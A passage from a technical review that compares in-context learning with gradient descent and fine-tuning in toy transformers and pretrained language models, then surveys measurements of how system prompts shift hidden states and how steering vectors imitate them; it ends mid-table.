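*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) analyzes a two-layer linear transformer with shared weights across layers and two-dimensional inputs. With fewer than 15 examples, the best preconditioner only rescales the gradient. From 15 examples on, it also rotates the gradient. The update still counts as preconditioned gradient descent, but it is a "gradient step" only in a loose sense, because it no longer follows the direction in which the loss falls fastest.

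### The rank-one updates as gradient steps

Dherin and colleagues start from the other end. Their rank-one theorem gives a weight change for any context, so one can add the context tokens one at a time and watch the weights change. Write $a_i$ for the attention output at the query token with the first $i$ context tokens present, and $W_i$ for the MLP's first weight matrix after the update that replaces those tokens. Each update starts from the original matrix $W_0$, so consecutive matrices differ by

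$$W_{i+1} - W_i = \frac{W_0\,(a_{i+1} - a_i)\,a_0^\top}{\|a_0\|^2}$$

The loss $L_i(W) = \mathrm{trace}(\Delta_i^\top W)$, where $\Delta_i = W_0\,(a_i - a_{i+1})\,a_0^\top$, has gradient $\Delta_i$, so the difference above is a gradient step of size $1/\|a_0\|^2$. If a token does not change the attention output, the step is zero.

In the earlier example with two prefix tokens, the query $(1,0)$ and $W_0 = I$, the attention output goes from $(4,0)$ to $(1,3)$ and then to $(0.8, 1.6)$. Only the first column of the matrix changes, by $(-0.75, 0.75)$ and then by $(-0.05, -0.35)$. If the tokens came in the opposite order, the changes would be $(-0.5,-0.5)$ and $(-0.3, 0.9)$, with the same total. Each token's loss therefore depends on the tokens before it, and it also depends on the query, whereas in ordinary training the loss on an example is a fixed function of the weights.

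The earlier caveat applies here because any sequence of weight changes can be written as gradient steps if the loss can differ at each step. For example, if a single weight moves from 0 to 5, then to $-2$, then to 1, the moves are gradient steps of size 1 on the losses $-5W$, $7W$ and $-3W$. Dherin and colleagues therefore see the content of their result in what the gradient measures, which is how much each token changes the attention output. This quantity is useful, but it does not measure whether the changes improve performance on a task.

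For specially chosen weights, however, the same updates do become steps on the squared error. Let the tokens be pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and let the MLP be a single linear layer with weights $[\omega_0, -1]$. The attention is linear, with each token as its own value, keys $(-\eta x_i, 0)$ and the query $(x, 0)$. With $\omega_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the attention output for the input 3 is

$$(3,0) - 0.3\,(1,3) - 0.6\,(2,6) = (1.5, -4.5)$$

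and the MLP turns this into 4.5. The rank-one theorem gives an update of $(1.5, 0)$, which changes the MLP's weights from $[0,-1]$ to $[1.5,-1]$. The first entry is now the regression weight after one gradient step. The two tokens contribute 0.3 and 1.2, exactly their shares of that step. Both shares use the errors at the starting weight, so the whole prompt amounts to one step on all the examples together. Updating after each example would give 1.38, as with the delta rule.

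Even here, if $x$ has several dimensions, the rank-one update keeps only the part of the gradient along $x$. It is the smallest update that works for that one query, while the full gradient step would work for every query.

### Comparison with fine-tuning and with a recurrent layer

To test learned rather than hand-chosen weights, Dherin and colleagues trained a one-block transformer on regression prompts with two-dimensional Gaussian inputs. They computed the implied update to the MLP's first matrix for prompts of increasing length. Separately, they fine-tuned the same matrix on the same examples, one at a time, with a tuned step size. The test loss fell similarly in both cases, and the updates pointed in similar directions.

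The similar loss curves are weak evidence that the implied update is a gradient step. The model had already learned to solve regression problems from prompts, so its implied updates had to lower the loss whatever algorithm it used. Alignment is more informative, but it is easy to achieve on this task. With many Gaussian inputs of equal variance, the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ points almost in the direction of the true weights. A gradient step, ridge regression and least squares would then all change a linear model's weights in nearly the same direction. Inputs with unequal variances would distinguish the algorithms better.

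In another test, Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a plain recurrent layer, which reads tokens in order and updates a single state vector. They measured how much each additional example changed the implied update. The changes shrank smoothly towards zero with attention but stayed large and erratic with the recurrent layer. Dherin and colleagues think this explains why standard recurrent networks are poor at in-context learning.

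But averaging alone would produce the smooth decline. If a head attends equally to 99 examples, adding one more can move its output only one hundredth of the way towards the new value, whether or not the model has learned anything. The result also doesn't extend to all recurrent networks. In *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) prove that recurrent layers able to multiply two functions of the input can reproduce linear attention exactly, by storing the sum of outer products in their state. A layer with 100 hidden units, trained to imitate linear attention on four-dimensional inputs, ended up using only 14, ten for the stored matrix and four for the query. Trained on linear regression, these networks learned the same algorithm as linear attention layers. Multiplication between stored keys, values and queries therefore seems to be the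 important ingredient, which attention has by design and a plain recurrent layer lacks.

### From regression to language models

The constructions prove the first of the two hypotheses that Shen and colleagues separate, which is that some weights make in-context learning a form of gradient descent. The training experiments show that ordinary optimization can find such weights if the training task is in-context regression. Neither the constructions nor the experiments establish the second hypothesis, which concerns models trained to predict text.

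The toy models' training loss directly rewards regression from examples, whereas a language model's loss rewards it only where it helps predict the next word. The closest matches to gradient descent came from linear attention with paired tokens. Softmax and layer normalization weakened the match, and models with more layers shifted to GD++ or least squares. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in large models, and regard it as one of possibly many mechanisms.

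The results for softmax attention and nonlinear functions do not close this gap, because Hu and colleagues built their weights by hand and Cheng and colleagues trained their models on regression data.

The toy work suggests sharper tests for a pretrained model than whether its accuracy rises with more examples. Rescaling the inputs distinguishes a stored preconditioner from least squares. Reordering the examples is another test, because a single step on all of them together gives the same result in any order. Han and colleagues observed that reordering can change a language model's answers, which already counts against the simplest version of the gradient-descent account.

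## Pretrained language models compared with real fine-tuning

A direct way to test the gradient-descent account is to put examples in a pretrained model's prompt, fine-tune a copy of the model on the same examples, and compare the two models. Dai and colleagues did this to support their derivation of in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

The comparison used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six classification datasets. The models classified movie reviews by sentiment (SST2, SST5 and MR), sentences by whether they were subjective (Subj), news by topic (AGNews), and pairs of statements by whether one followed from the other (CB). Each prompt contained up to 32 examples.

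Dai and colleagues made the fine-tuning resemble prompting as closely as they could. It changed only the key and value matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and took one gradient step per example, in the same order as in the prompt. They chose the examples (from seven random draws) and the learning rate (usually from 36 values) by accuracy on the validation data, which they also used for the reported results. For the smaller model, these were:

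| Dataset | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy with examples in context | Fine-tuning's corrections also right in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 70.5% | 73.9% | 92.7% | 91.8% |
| SST5 | 39.3% | 39.5% | 45.0% | 66.7% |
| MR | 65.9% | 73.0% | 89.0% | 97.1% |
| Subj | 72.6% | 77.8% | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| AGNews | 46.3% | 65.3% | 79.2% | 83.1% |
| CB | 37.5% | 55.4% | 57.1% | 87.5% |

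The last column covers only the items that the model got wrong at first and right after fine-tuning. In-context learning also corrected most of these, on average 86% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

However, any accurate method would score well on this measure. On SST2, in-context learning correctly classified 92.7% of all reviews and 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected, so it did no better on the corrected reviews than on reviews overall. The same is true of Subj. On SST5 and CB, the overlap is larger than accuracy alone would suggest, but CB has only 56 validation items. The measure also ignores the items that fine-tuning got wrong. For at least 19% of SST2 reviews, in-context learning was right and fine-tuning was wrong.

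### Similar changes inside the model

Dai and colleagues also compared how the prompt and the fine-tuning changed each layer's attention output at the last token. The cosine between the two changes averaged 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one, versus about 0 for random changes. The two changes are related, but they point in mostly different directions, since a cosine of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees.

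Two other measures gave similarly modest results. Fine-tuning made the attention scores on the question's own tokens more like those in the prompted run, raising the average cosine from 0.34 to 0.44 in the smaller model and from 0.36 to 0.43 in the larger. The other measure ranked the training tokens by how strongly the test query matched them. For the fine-tuned model, which no longer sees these tokens, Dai and colleagues used dot products with query vectors recorded during training. The rank correlation with in-context attention was about 0.2, so the two rankings agreed on the order of roughly 60% of pairs. Some agreement is likely regardless of how the model learns, because both rankings depend on how well the tokens' vectors match.

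Dai and colleagues then used their theory to design a new attention layer. Gradient descent with momentum adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to each step. If value vectors act as gradients, a fading sum of earlier values might improve attention in the same way:

$$o_t = \mathrm{Attn}(V, K, q_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\eta^{\,t-i}\, v_i, \qquad 0 < \eta < 1$$

Dai and colleagues trained two models with 350 million parameters from scratch, one with the extra term and one without. The term lowered perplexity on 1,024-token texts from 15.14 to 15.02 and raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. This is weak support for the theory, because the term also gives more weight to recent tokens, and they cite earlier evidence that such a bias helps language models.

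### Random vectors and untrained networks

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with the smaller GPT model and found problems with the measures and the baseline.

The first problem was that Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length 1 before subtracting. Suppose the output without examples is $(1,0,0)$, the prompt adds $(0,\sqrt3,0)$ and fine-tuning adds $(0,0,\sqrt3)$. The two changes are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. But both new outputs have length 2, so after scaling the changes become $(-0.5,\ 0.87,\ 0)$ and $(-0.5,\ 0,\ 0.87)$, with a cosine of 0.25. Scaling shrinks the original vector in both outputs, which adds the same $-0.5$ to both changes. Without scaling, the average cosine in the real model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

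The comparison of attention scores had a related flaw. It used the scores themselves, which include everything that neither method changed. When Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in the scores instead, the average cosine fell from 0.44 to 0.27.

The second problem was that random vectors are too weak a baseline. Deutch and colleagues ran the same comparison on networks with untrained weights, which cannot learn in context, so any similarity there must have some other cause. The table gives average cosines over the five datasets in this test. Its last row is for a modified form of gradient descent, explained below.

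| Network | Training method | Change in attention output | Change in attention scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | ordinary gradient descent | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Untrained, except embeddings and normalization | ordinary gradient descent | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Completely untrained | ordinary gradient descent | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Pretrained | layer by layer | 0.17 | 0.32 |

For attention outputs, the untrained networks did at least as well as the pretrained one, so this similarity is not evidence that pretraining teaches a model to imitate fine-tuning. For attention scores, the pretrained model had a higher average and scored higher on three of the five datasets. Deutch and colleagues describe the untrained scores as "at least as good", which overstates the result for attention scores.

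### Gradients need information from higher layers

Deutch and colleagues also raise an objection that does not depend on any measure. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. In fine-tuning, a layer's gradient starts from the error at the top of the network and passes down through the layers above it. A single forward pass cannot compute this gradient because it reaches the lower layers before the error exists.

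They therefore tried a version of gradient descent in which each layer learns from information it could have:

1. Take a token's vector after an attention layer and apply the model's final normalization and output matrix. This gives an early prediction of the next token.
2. Calculate the loss for this prediction.
3. Update only that layer's weights, treating its inputs as fixed.
4. Do this for every layer, then move on to the next token.

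The new method raised the average cosine across the six datasets from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores. AGNews was the exception, where both values fell. For attention scores, the new method also beat the untrained networks on every dataset where Deutch and colleagues tested those networks.

The improvement might simply be due to the much larger layer-by-layer gradients, since Deutch and colleagues kept the learning rates chosen for ordinary gradient descent. They call their results mixed, and the cosine similarities are still low.

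Their objection applies to gradient descent on the language model's own weights, which is what Dai and colleagues proposed. In the toy models, the gradient belongs to a small regression model that exists only in the hidden states. A layer can calculate that gradient from its inputs, so evidence against Dai and colleagues' proposal does not refute the claim about toy models.

### Weights and the order of examples

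Shen and colleagues challenge both claims. They point out that the hand-built weights for a gradient step are almost all zeros. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer near-zero entries. This objection is weak because rotating the coordinates of the hidden states would fill in the zeros without changing the computation.

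They also object that the hand-built weights include a factor $\eta/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, but a model's stored weights cannot change with the prompt. They tracked GPT-J between 310,000 and 380,000 steps of pretraining and found that its weights kept changing while its in-context accuracy stayed about the same, so a proof for one particular setting of the weights cannot explain the model's ability to learn in context.

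Shen and colleagues' main theoretical argument is that in-context learning depends on the order of the examples, unlike a gradient step on all of them together. To measure the difference, they gave LLaMA-7B eight AGNews examples in ten orders and calculated how much the output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more for in-context learning than for fine-tuning, with similar results for Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

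Deutch and colleagues reply that the discrepancy disappears if gradient descent takes one example at a time, as in the experiments by Dai and colleagues. Shen and colleagues had tested two variants of gradient descent whose results can depend on the order of the examples, and found that in-context learning was still more sensitive to it. But they trained for up to 200 passes through the examples and measured every 20 passes. The effect of order faded as training went on, so their measurements are weak evidence about the single pass that Dai and colleagues used.

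### Differences in the output probabilities

Shen and colleagues then compared the models' predictions. They gave LLaMA-7B between one and eight examples from four datasets in a prompt, and fine-tuned copies of the model on the same examples. In some runs they trained all the weights. In others they trained only the value matrix of one middle or deep layer, where the toy-model research suggested an internal regression model might be. For each test item, they counted how many tokens two models shared among their ten most probable next tokens.

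Two prompts with the same examples in different orders agreed with each other more than either agreed with any fine-tuned model. But fine-tuned models with different learning rates or training times usually had little in common either. Some of the gap therefore comes from the instability of fine-tuning on so few examples, rather than from a specific difference between fine-tuning and in-context learning.

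With a single example, in-context learning had similar accuracy to one of the fine-tuned models on every dataset. But the best-matching training setup varied by dataset, and the output probabilities differed widely. With more examples, in-context learning usually improved faster than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 512 examples instead of eight raised accuracy from 42% to 69% on AGNews and from 49% to 75% on SST-2, roughly what in-context learning achieved with a few examples. The gap between the two methods was similar in models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

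### Better fine-tuning and newer models

The accuracy gap depends partly on how well researchers tune the training. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, compared the two methods on six simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, capitals or French translations. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B and chose the training settings on 30 separate items. Average accuracy was:

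| Examples | In context | Fine-tuning all weights | LoRA | Rank-one update to one MLP matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.7% | 68.1% | 70.4% | 77.3% |
| 8 | 85.1% | 79.5% | 81.2% | 85.2% |
| 16 | 89.3% | 86.3% | 87.9% | 88.4% |
| 32 | 89.6% | 90.5% | 89.8% | 88.6% |

In-context learning clearly outperformed full fine-tuning with four examples, but not with 32. The much larger gaps in the earlier studies therefore cannot be a general property of the two methods.

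With 16 examples, the fine-tuned models gave the same answer as the prompted model on 81–83% of test items. That agreement is only slightly higher than accuracy alone would produce, because two unrelated methods that are right 89% and 88% of the time would both be right on about 78% of items. When the prompted model was wrong, the fine-tuned models repeated its mistake only 13–18% of the time.

Skianis and Likas also compared the changes in the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The cosine averaged 0.41 to 0.54 across the changed layers and reached 0.72 to 0.82 after the last one. These values are not comparable with the much lower ones from 2022, because they averaged the changes over all test items before taking the cosine, which removes the differences between queries. Their result shows that the average effects of prompting and fine-tuning are similar, especially near the output,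 where any two methods that lead to the same answers are likely to converge.

But high accuracy does not require a change similar to the prompt's effect. In another experiment, the AI model Gemini 4 Argon edited the weights of Llama-3.2-1B without gradient descent. On two arithmetic tasks, the edited models got every test item right, but the cosine similarity between the change and the prompt's effect was about 0.

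In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), two of whom had worked on the LLaMA comparison, used Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the examples from the prompt until training converged, then compared its attention outputs at the answer tokens with those of the prompted model. The outputs were more alike in the first and last layers than in the middle ones, where Mishra and colleagues expect the model to process the examples as a whole.

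They then tried to make fine-tuning behave more like prompting. They recorded the attention outputs in a prompted run and trained low-rank weight changes to reproduce them without the examples in the prompt. They then fine-tuned the resulting model on the correct answers in the usual way. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B with four training examples. The calibration error, in brackets, is the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

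| Task | In context | Ordinary fine-tuning | Matching activations, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (SST2) | 85.4% (0.13) | 65.2% (0.22) | 90.4% (0.06) |
| Financial news sentiment | 63.6% (0.12) | 67.4% (0.31) | 78.7% (0.16) |
| News topics (AGNews) | 30.0% (0.13) | 27.9% (0.52) | 31.8% (0.35) |
| True-or-false reasoning (StrategyQA) | 66.0% (0.07) | 52.4% (0.29) | 62.4% (0.29) |

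The extra step moved the activations closer to those of the prompted model and improved accuracy on all four tasks. So weights that better reproduce the prompt's effect exist, but training on the answers alone did not produce them. If in-context learning and fine-tuning were the same procedure, the extra step should have made little difference.

### Generalizing beyond the examples

A model can give the same answers to familiar questions after prompting and after fine-tuning, yet learn different things from the same text. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tests this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, using made-up facts that could not have been in its training data. One dataset describes fictional celebrities, for instance by naming a person and then the film she directed. The test gives the description and asks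 for the name.

The model got nearly all of these questions right when the whole dataset was in its context. After fine-tuning on the same data, it got almost none right, because it always preferred names that had appeared as answers in training. This is strong evidence against the claim that a prompt acts like fine-tuning on its text, because the model could use the facts in both directions when they were in the prompt but in only one direction after fine-tuning.

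In-context learning had a smaller advantage on other tests, though it was still large for syllogisms. It was weaker for reversed comparisons between nonsense words. Lampinen and colleagues also built a network of facts about 110 categories, modeled on real animals and objects but with invented names. Here, fine-tuning did better than chance even on reversed facts, perhaps because related facts in the training data pointed to the same answer. When the training data contained only one fact about a category, neither method did well.

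Lampinen and colleagues greatly improved fine-tuning by having a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training texts, then adding these to the training data. In many cases, fine-tuning then did better than in-context learning. The weights can therefore store facts in a form that works in both directions, but gradient descent on the original sentences alone does not store them that way.

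Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, reached a different result on artificial languages. They tested 18 models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They gave the models strings generated by an invented grammar, either in the prompt or as training data. To test whether a model had learned the grammar, they checked whether it assigned valid strings a higher probability than strings with a single error, and scored this from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

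After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With in-context learning on up to 32 strings, average scores ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 models to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Given equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning was better in most models, though in-context learning came close in Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. The two methods did about equally well on test strings from a changed grammar, and both succeeded only if the change was small.

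This is consistent with the result for reversed facts, because recognizing a valid string depends on patterns that the training strings already show, while reversing a fact requires an inference that the training text never states. Which method looks better therefore depends partly on the type of test. Ghosh and colleagues also attribute the conflicting results of earlier studies to unequal conditions, such as different model sizes, different numbers of examples, or fine-tuning that stopped after a few passes.

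Their study contains further evidence that models learn differently from prompting and fine-tuning. They calculated how difficult the same test strings were for each model after prompting and after fine-tuning. The correlation between the two sets of scores was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. The two methods may therefore give similar results with few examples because the model has learned little from either. Replacing the symbols with rarely used tokens hurt in-context learning more than fine-tuning, even though the grammar was the same. Repeating the examples also made in-context learning worse, whereas fine-tuning normally goes through its examples several times.

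Fine-tuning can also make a skill depend on how the question is worded. Skianis and Likas tested their models with five wordings that differed from the training format. The fine-tuned models averaged between 17% and 30%, while prompts with 16 examples reached 80%. The comparison favors prompting because the prompt examples used the new wording and the training examples did not. But it shows that a weight change can match a prompt on one format and fail on another, which a fixed replacement for the prompt should not do.

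### What remains of the gradient-descent hypothesis

The claim that a prompt acts like gradient descent on the model's own weights now has little support. Dai and colleagues reported similarities between prompting and fine-tuning in attention outputs, but these are small and also appear in untrained networks. Later studies found differences in activations, output probabilities and generalization. Dherin and colleagues compared implied updates with fine-tuning only in a toy regression model, so their result does not show whether the claim holds for language models.

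It is still possible that a pretrained model runs gradient descent on a small internal model for some tasks, as the toy transformers do. Shen and colleagues could test only a few guesses about where such a model might be, because trying every subset of the weights is computationally infeasible. Deutch and colleagues note that their measures assume a gradient step in every layer, so they could miss a process that uses only some layers.

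## Measurements: how a prompt's effect varies by query and position

The gate formula shows that the context shift can change from one query token to the next, but not how much it varies in a trained language model or whether that variation affects the model's behavior.

Heyman and Vandeputte measured context shifts in chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They gave a model an instruction, for example to be sycophantic, let it write a response, and compared runs of that response with and without the instruction. Write $\Delta_i$ for the shift at response token $i$, accumulated over all layers up to a given one. It reduces to a constant steering vector along $r$ under two assumptions, a single direction and equal size:

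$$\Delta_i = c_i\, r \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \|\Delta_i\| = \|\Delta_j\| \ \text{ for every } i, j$$

### Where the shift is large

The size of the shift varies across tokens, contrary to the assumption that it is equal. In layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction to be sycophantic changed activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. The effect was similarly uneven for other traits and models. The shifts were consistently larger at sentence boundaries and at "branching points", where the response could become more or less sycophantic.

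A plausible reason is that both runs process the same response. Once the response contains "I wholeheartedly", the next words will probably express agreement even without the instruction, so the instruction has little effect. At the start of a new sentence, the instruction can still change what comes next.

The shifts also vary by layer and are larger on average in later layers. Layers that change many tokens alternate with layers that change almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question. The tokens with the largest shifts are mostly the same from layer to layer. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer chosen for single-layer steering was either the last one with a large contribution of its own or the one just after it. The accumulated shift levels off at about that depth.

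### Comparing tokens across many prompts

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, covered more prompts and models with a coarser measure. They ran 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 100 queries, with each of 20 system prompts and with none. At every layer they compared the tokens' activations with and without the prompt, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that equals 1 if two sets of vectors have the same geometry. They counted a layer as changed if the score fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, the average share of changed layers was:

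| Type of system prompt | Layers changed |
|---|---|
| Persona | 50.3% |
| Output format | 44.5% |
| Subject area | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal instruction | 4.9% |

The safety prompts were slightly longer than the persona prompts, so length does not explain the ranking. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions but do not act on them deeply.

The measure is a poor basis for that conclusion. CKA first subtracts the average over tokens from each set of activations. If three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 6, and a prompt adds 10 to each, the values after subtraction are $-2$, $-1$ and 3 both with and without the prompt, and the score stays at 1. A low percentage can therefore mean that a prompt has a weak effect, or that it has a strong effect that hardly varies between tokens, in which case a constant steering vector would work well. The queries were also general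 ones about facts, reasoning and creative writing, so the model probably had little to refuse under the safety prompts.

Usama and Chang also found that telling a model it has no restrictions changes the layers in nearly the same pattern as telling it to refuse, with a correlation of 0.997. They take this to mean that both instructions use the same pathways. But they prove that, for small changes, the drop in CKA depends on the square of the change, so a shift and its exact opposite lower the score about equally.

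The high percentages are more informative because CKA ignores a uniform shift, so a persona prompt must affect different tokens differently in about half the layers. This agrees with the uneven sizes Heyman and Vandeputte measured.

Innocenti and Achour compared the rank-one weight updates at different positions in their regression model and found a similar pattern of cosines in every block. The updates within a block share the same row vector, so each cosine compares only their column vectors. These depend on the examples at those positions as well as on the context's effect, so the similar patterns may reflect similarity between the tokens themselves.

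The last token's updates showed no such consistency across blocks, but we should expect this inconsistency regardless of the context's effect. Each entry in an update's column corresponds to one of the MLP's hidden units, and the order of these units in one block is unrelated to their order in another.

### A strength for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte keep the assumption of a single direction but let the strength vary. Their replacement model computes the strength from the token's own hidden state $h_i$:

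$$h_i \;\rightarrow\; h_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h_i + b)\; r$$

Training sets $w$, $b$ and $r$ separately for each trait and layer, and $\alpha$ controls the overall strength. The gate depends on the token's hidden state $h_i$, so the shift can differ from token to token. If $w\cdot h_i + b$ is 3 at one token and $-1$ at the next, then with $\alpha = 1$ the model adds $3r$ to the first token and nothing to the second.

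Where the ReLU is active, the added vector equals $\alpha\,(r w^\top) h_i + \alpha b\, r$, which is a rank-one matrix applied to the hidden state plus a constant steering vector. All the trained quantities stay fixed for new inputs, so the method is an attempt at a fixed replacement, although the vector it adds varies with $h_i$.

Heyman and Vandeputte trained versions that steer one layer and versions that steer every layer. They compared training to match the prompted run's hidden states, at the steered layer and all later ones, with training to maximize the probability of the prompted response. For comparison, they also trained constant vectors with the same two goals. They generally used only responses in which the prompt had worked.

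They first tested three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. A language model scored each response for the trait and for coherence. Stronger steering usually brings out more of the trait but eventually garbles the text, so they compared the methods at the strength where responses were as coherent as the prompted ones. The table gives the average trait score out of 100. The steering methods below the first row were trained to match hidden states.

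| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Strength per token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Strength per token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Using a separate strength for each token raised the score by 9 to 25 points when one layer was steered, but made little difference when all layers were. With all layers steered, constant vectors scored higher than the prompt on two of the three models, so they can work well even though the prompt's shift varies in size. But on Qwen they scored 12 points above the prompt, so they were not reproducing its outputs.

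### Instructions that one direction cannot carry

Constant vectors did much worse on IFEval, a set of instructions that a script can check, such as writing in lowercase or using JSON. Averaged over four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the shares of correctly followed format instructions were:

| Method | Trained to match hidden states | Trained to make the response probable |
|---|---|---|
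| Constant vector, one layer | 11% | 14% |
| Strength per token, one layer | 35% | 62% |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 22% | 55% |
| Strength per token, all layers | 59% | 68% |

The models followed 72% of the instructions when given them in the prompt and 10% with neither prompt nor steering. A single-layer constant vector therefore had almost no effect. This may be partly due to tuning, because Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the overall strength at 1 here instead of searching for the best value.

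For several types of instruction, training hardly reduced the difference from the prompted hidden states. Heyman and Vandeputte infer that a single direction cannot capture the prompt's effect in these cases, even if its strength can vary by token. This is their main evidence about the single-direction assumption, which they tested only by how well their models fit. Training on the response text worked better, presumably because the model only has to produce the right words, and can do so with hidden states that differ from the prompted ones.

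Some of the instructions also include a number or phrase, such as how many sections to write, and a single direction per instruction type cannot specify it. With these instructions excluded, the all-layer version with a separate strength for each token outperformed the prompt on three of the four models when trained on the text.

Adding steering to the prompt worked better than the prompt alone. For example, single-layer steering with its strength set for each token raised accuracy from 72.5% to 89.8% on Phi-3-mini and from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma-2-9B, although coherence fell slightly.

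The third benchmark, AxBench, tests 500 concepts on each of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Its score runs from 0 to 2 and combines presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the question. Steering all layers with a separate strength for each token scored 0.87 on the smaller model and 1.12 on the larger, compared with 0.73 and 1.08 for prompting. Steering all layers with constant vectors scored 0.78 and 1.05. The smaller model's gain over prompting came from expressing the concept more strongly, while the relevance of its answers fell from 1.76 to 1.43.

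Varying the strength did not help in one AxBench test, where single-layer steering trained to match hidden states scored 0.90 on the larger model with either a constant or a variable strength. The benefit of varying the strength therefore depends on the instruction, the model and the number of steered layers. All these tests used one instruction at a time, and Heyman and Vandeputte do not present the method as a drop-in replacement for full system prompts.

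### Fidelity to the prompt's effect

To test whether steering reproduces the prompt's effect inside the model, Heyman and Vandeputte compared the two changes in hidden state on the same response. If $\Delta_i$ is the change caused by the prompt and $\tilde\Delta_i$ the change caused by steering, the relative error is

$$\frac{\|\Delta_i - \tilde\Delta_i\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}$$

Without steering, $\tilde\Delta_i$ is zero and the error is 1. Adding a constant vector at a single layer gave an average error above 1 at that layer, so by this measure the hidden states were further from those of the prompted run than they were without steering. In later layers, the error fell below 1.

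The vector can still be useful at the steered layer when the error is above 1, because the formula gives a lot of weight to tokens that the prompt barely changes. Suppose the prompt shifts four tokens along the same direction by 8, 1, 1 and 2, and steering shifts each by their average, 3. The relative errors are 0.625, 2, 2 and 0.5, which average 1.28, but steering reduces the total squared error from 70 to 34. The result shows that the constant vector disturbs tokens that the prompt barely changes.

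Constant vectors added at all layers had low errors when trained to match the prompted hidden states, because later layers can make a constant vector's effect vary between tokens. Even when a constant vector was added only at layer 16, the change at layer 26 started to resemble the prompt's pattern of strong effects on some tokens and weak effects on others.

The all-layer model with a strength per token matched the prompt's effect most closely. For sycophancy on Llama-3.2-3B, Heyman and Vandeputte compared it with other prompts that asked for the same trait in different words. From layer 10 on, steering produced hidden states closer to the original prompt's than the reworded prompts did. This is good evidence that one simple instruction has an approximate fixed replacement. However, both runs processed a response that the prompted model had already written, so small errors could not change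 the words and accumulate.

Similar hidden states do not show that the mechanism is the same. The two all-layer methods reached similar hidden states from the early middle layers on, but their steering vectors at each layer had low cosine similarity. Training adjusts the vectors at all layers together, so one layer can compensate for another. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore advise against reading a trained vector as a description of what the prompt does at that layer. They suggest testing this instead by replacing one layer at a time in an otherwise prompted run.

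### Shifting a token that others attend to

Ordinary steering changes the hidden state of the token whose output we want to alter, whereas a prompt gives later tokens something to attend to. Zhu and Zhu imitate a prompt by shifting the hidden state of an earlier token, so that later tokens attend to the shifted state.

In the simplest case, the prompt is one token $p$ placed after the last input token $t$. Let $m_t$ and $m_p$ be their attention masses for one head and one query, and $v_t$ and $v_p$ their values. If we delete $p$, the head's output stays the same provided that the shifted token has the mass and value

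$$m'_t = m_t + m_p, \qquad v'_t = \frac{m_t v_t + m_p v_p}{m_t + m_p}$$

Moving the hidden state of $t$ part of the way towards that of $p$ gives the right value, but usually the wrong mass. Correcting the mass takes a direction $z$ that changes the attention score without changing the value:

$$W_V z = 0, \qquad q \cdot W_K z \neq 0$$

This is Zhu and Zhu's condition for an exact match, and it is easy to satisfy in a large model. If $W_V$ maps 4,096 dimensions to 128, at least 3,968 independent directions have no effect on the value, and only one of them has to affect the score.

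For example, let each hidden state consist of two numbers, a key and a value. The input has one token with key 0 and value 8, followed by $t$ with key 0 and value 4. The prompt token has key $\ln 3$ and value 0. For the query 1, the masses are 1, 1 and 3, so the output is $(8 + 4 + 0)/5 = 2.4$. Without the prompt token, moving $t$ to key $\ln 4$ and value 1 gives it a mass of 4, and the output is again $(8 + 4\times1)/5 = 2.4$. The table applies the same shift to other queries and compares it with adding $-3.6$ to the head's output, which is also exact for the query 1:

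| Query | No prompt | With prompt | Shifted token | Constant added to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
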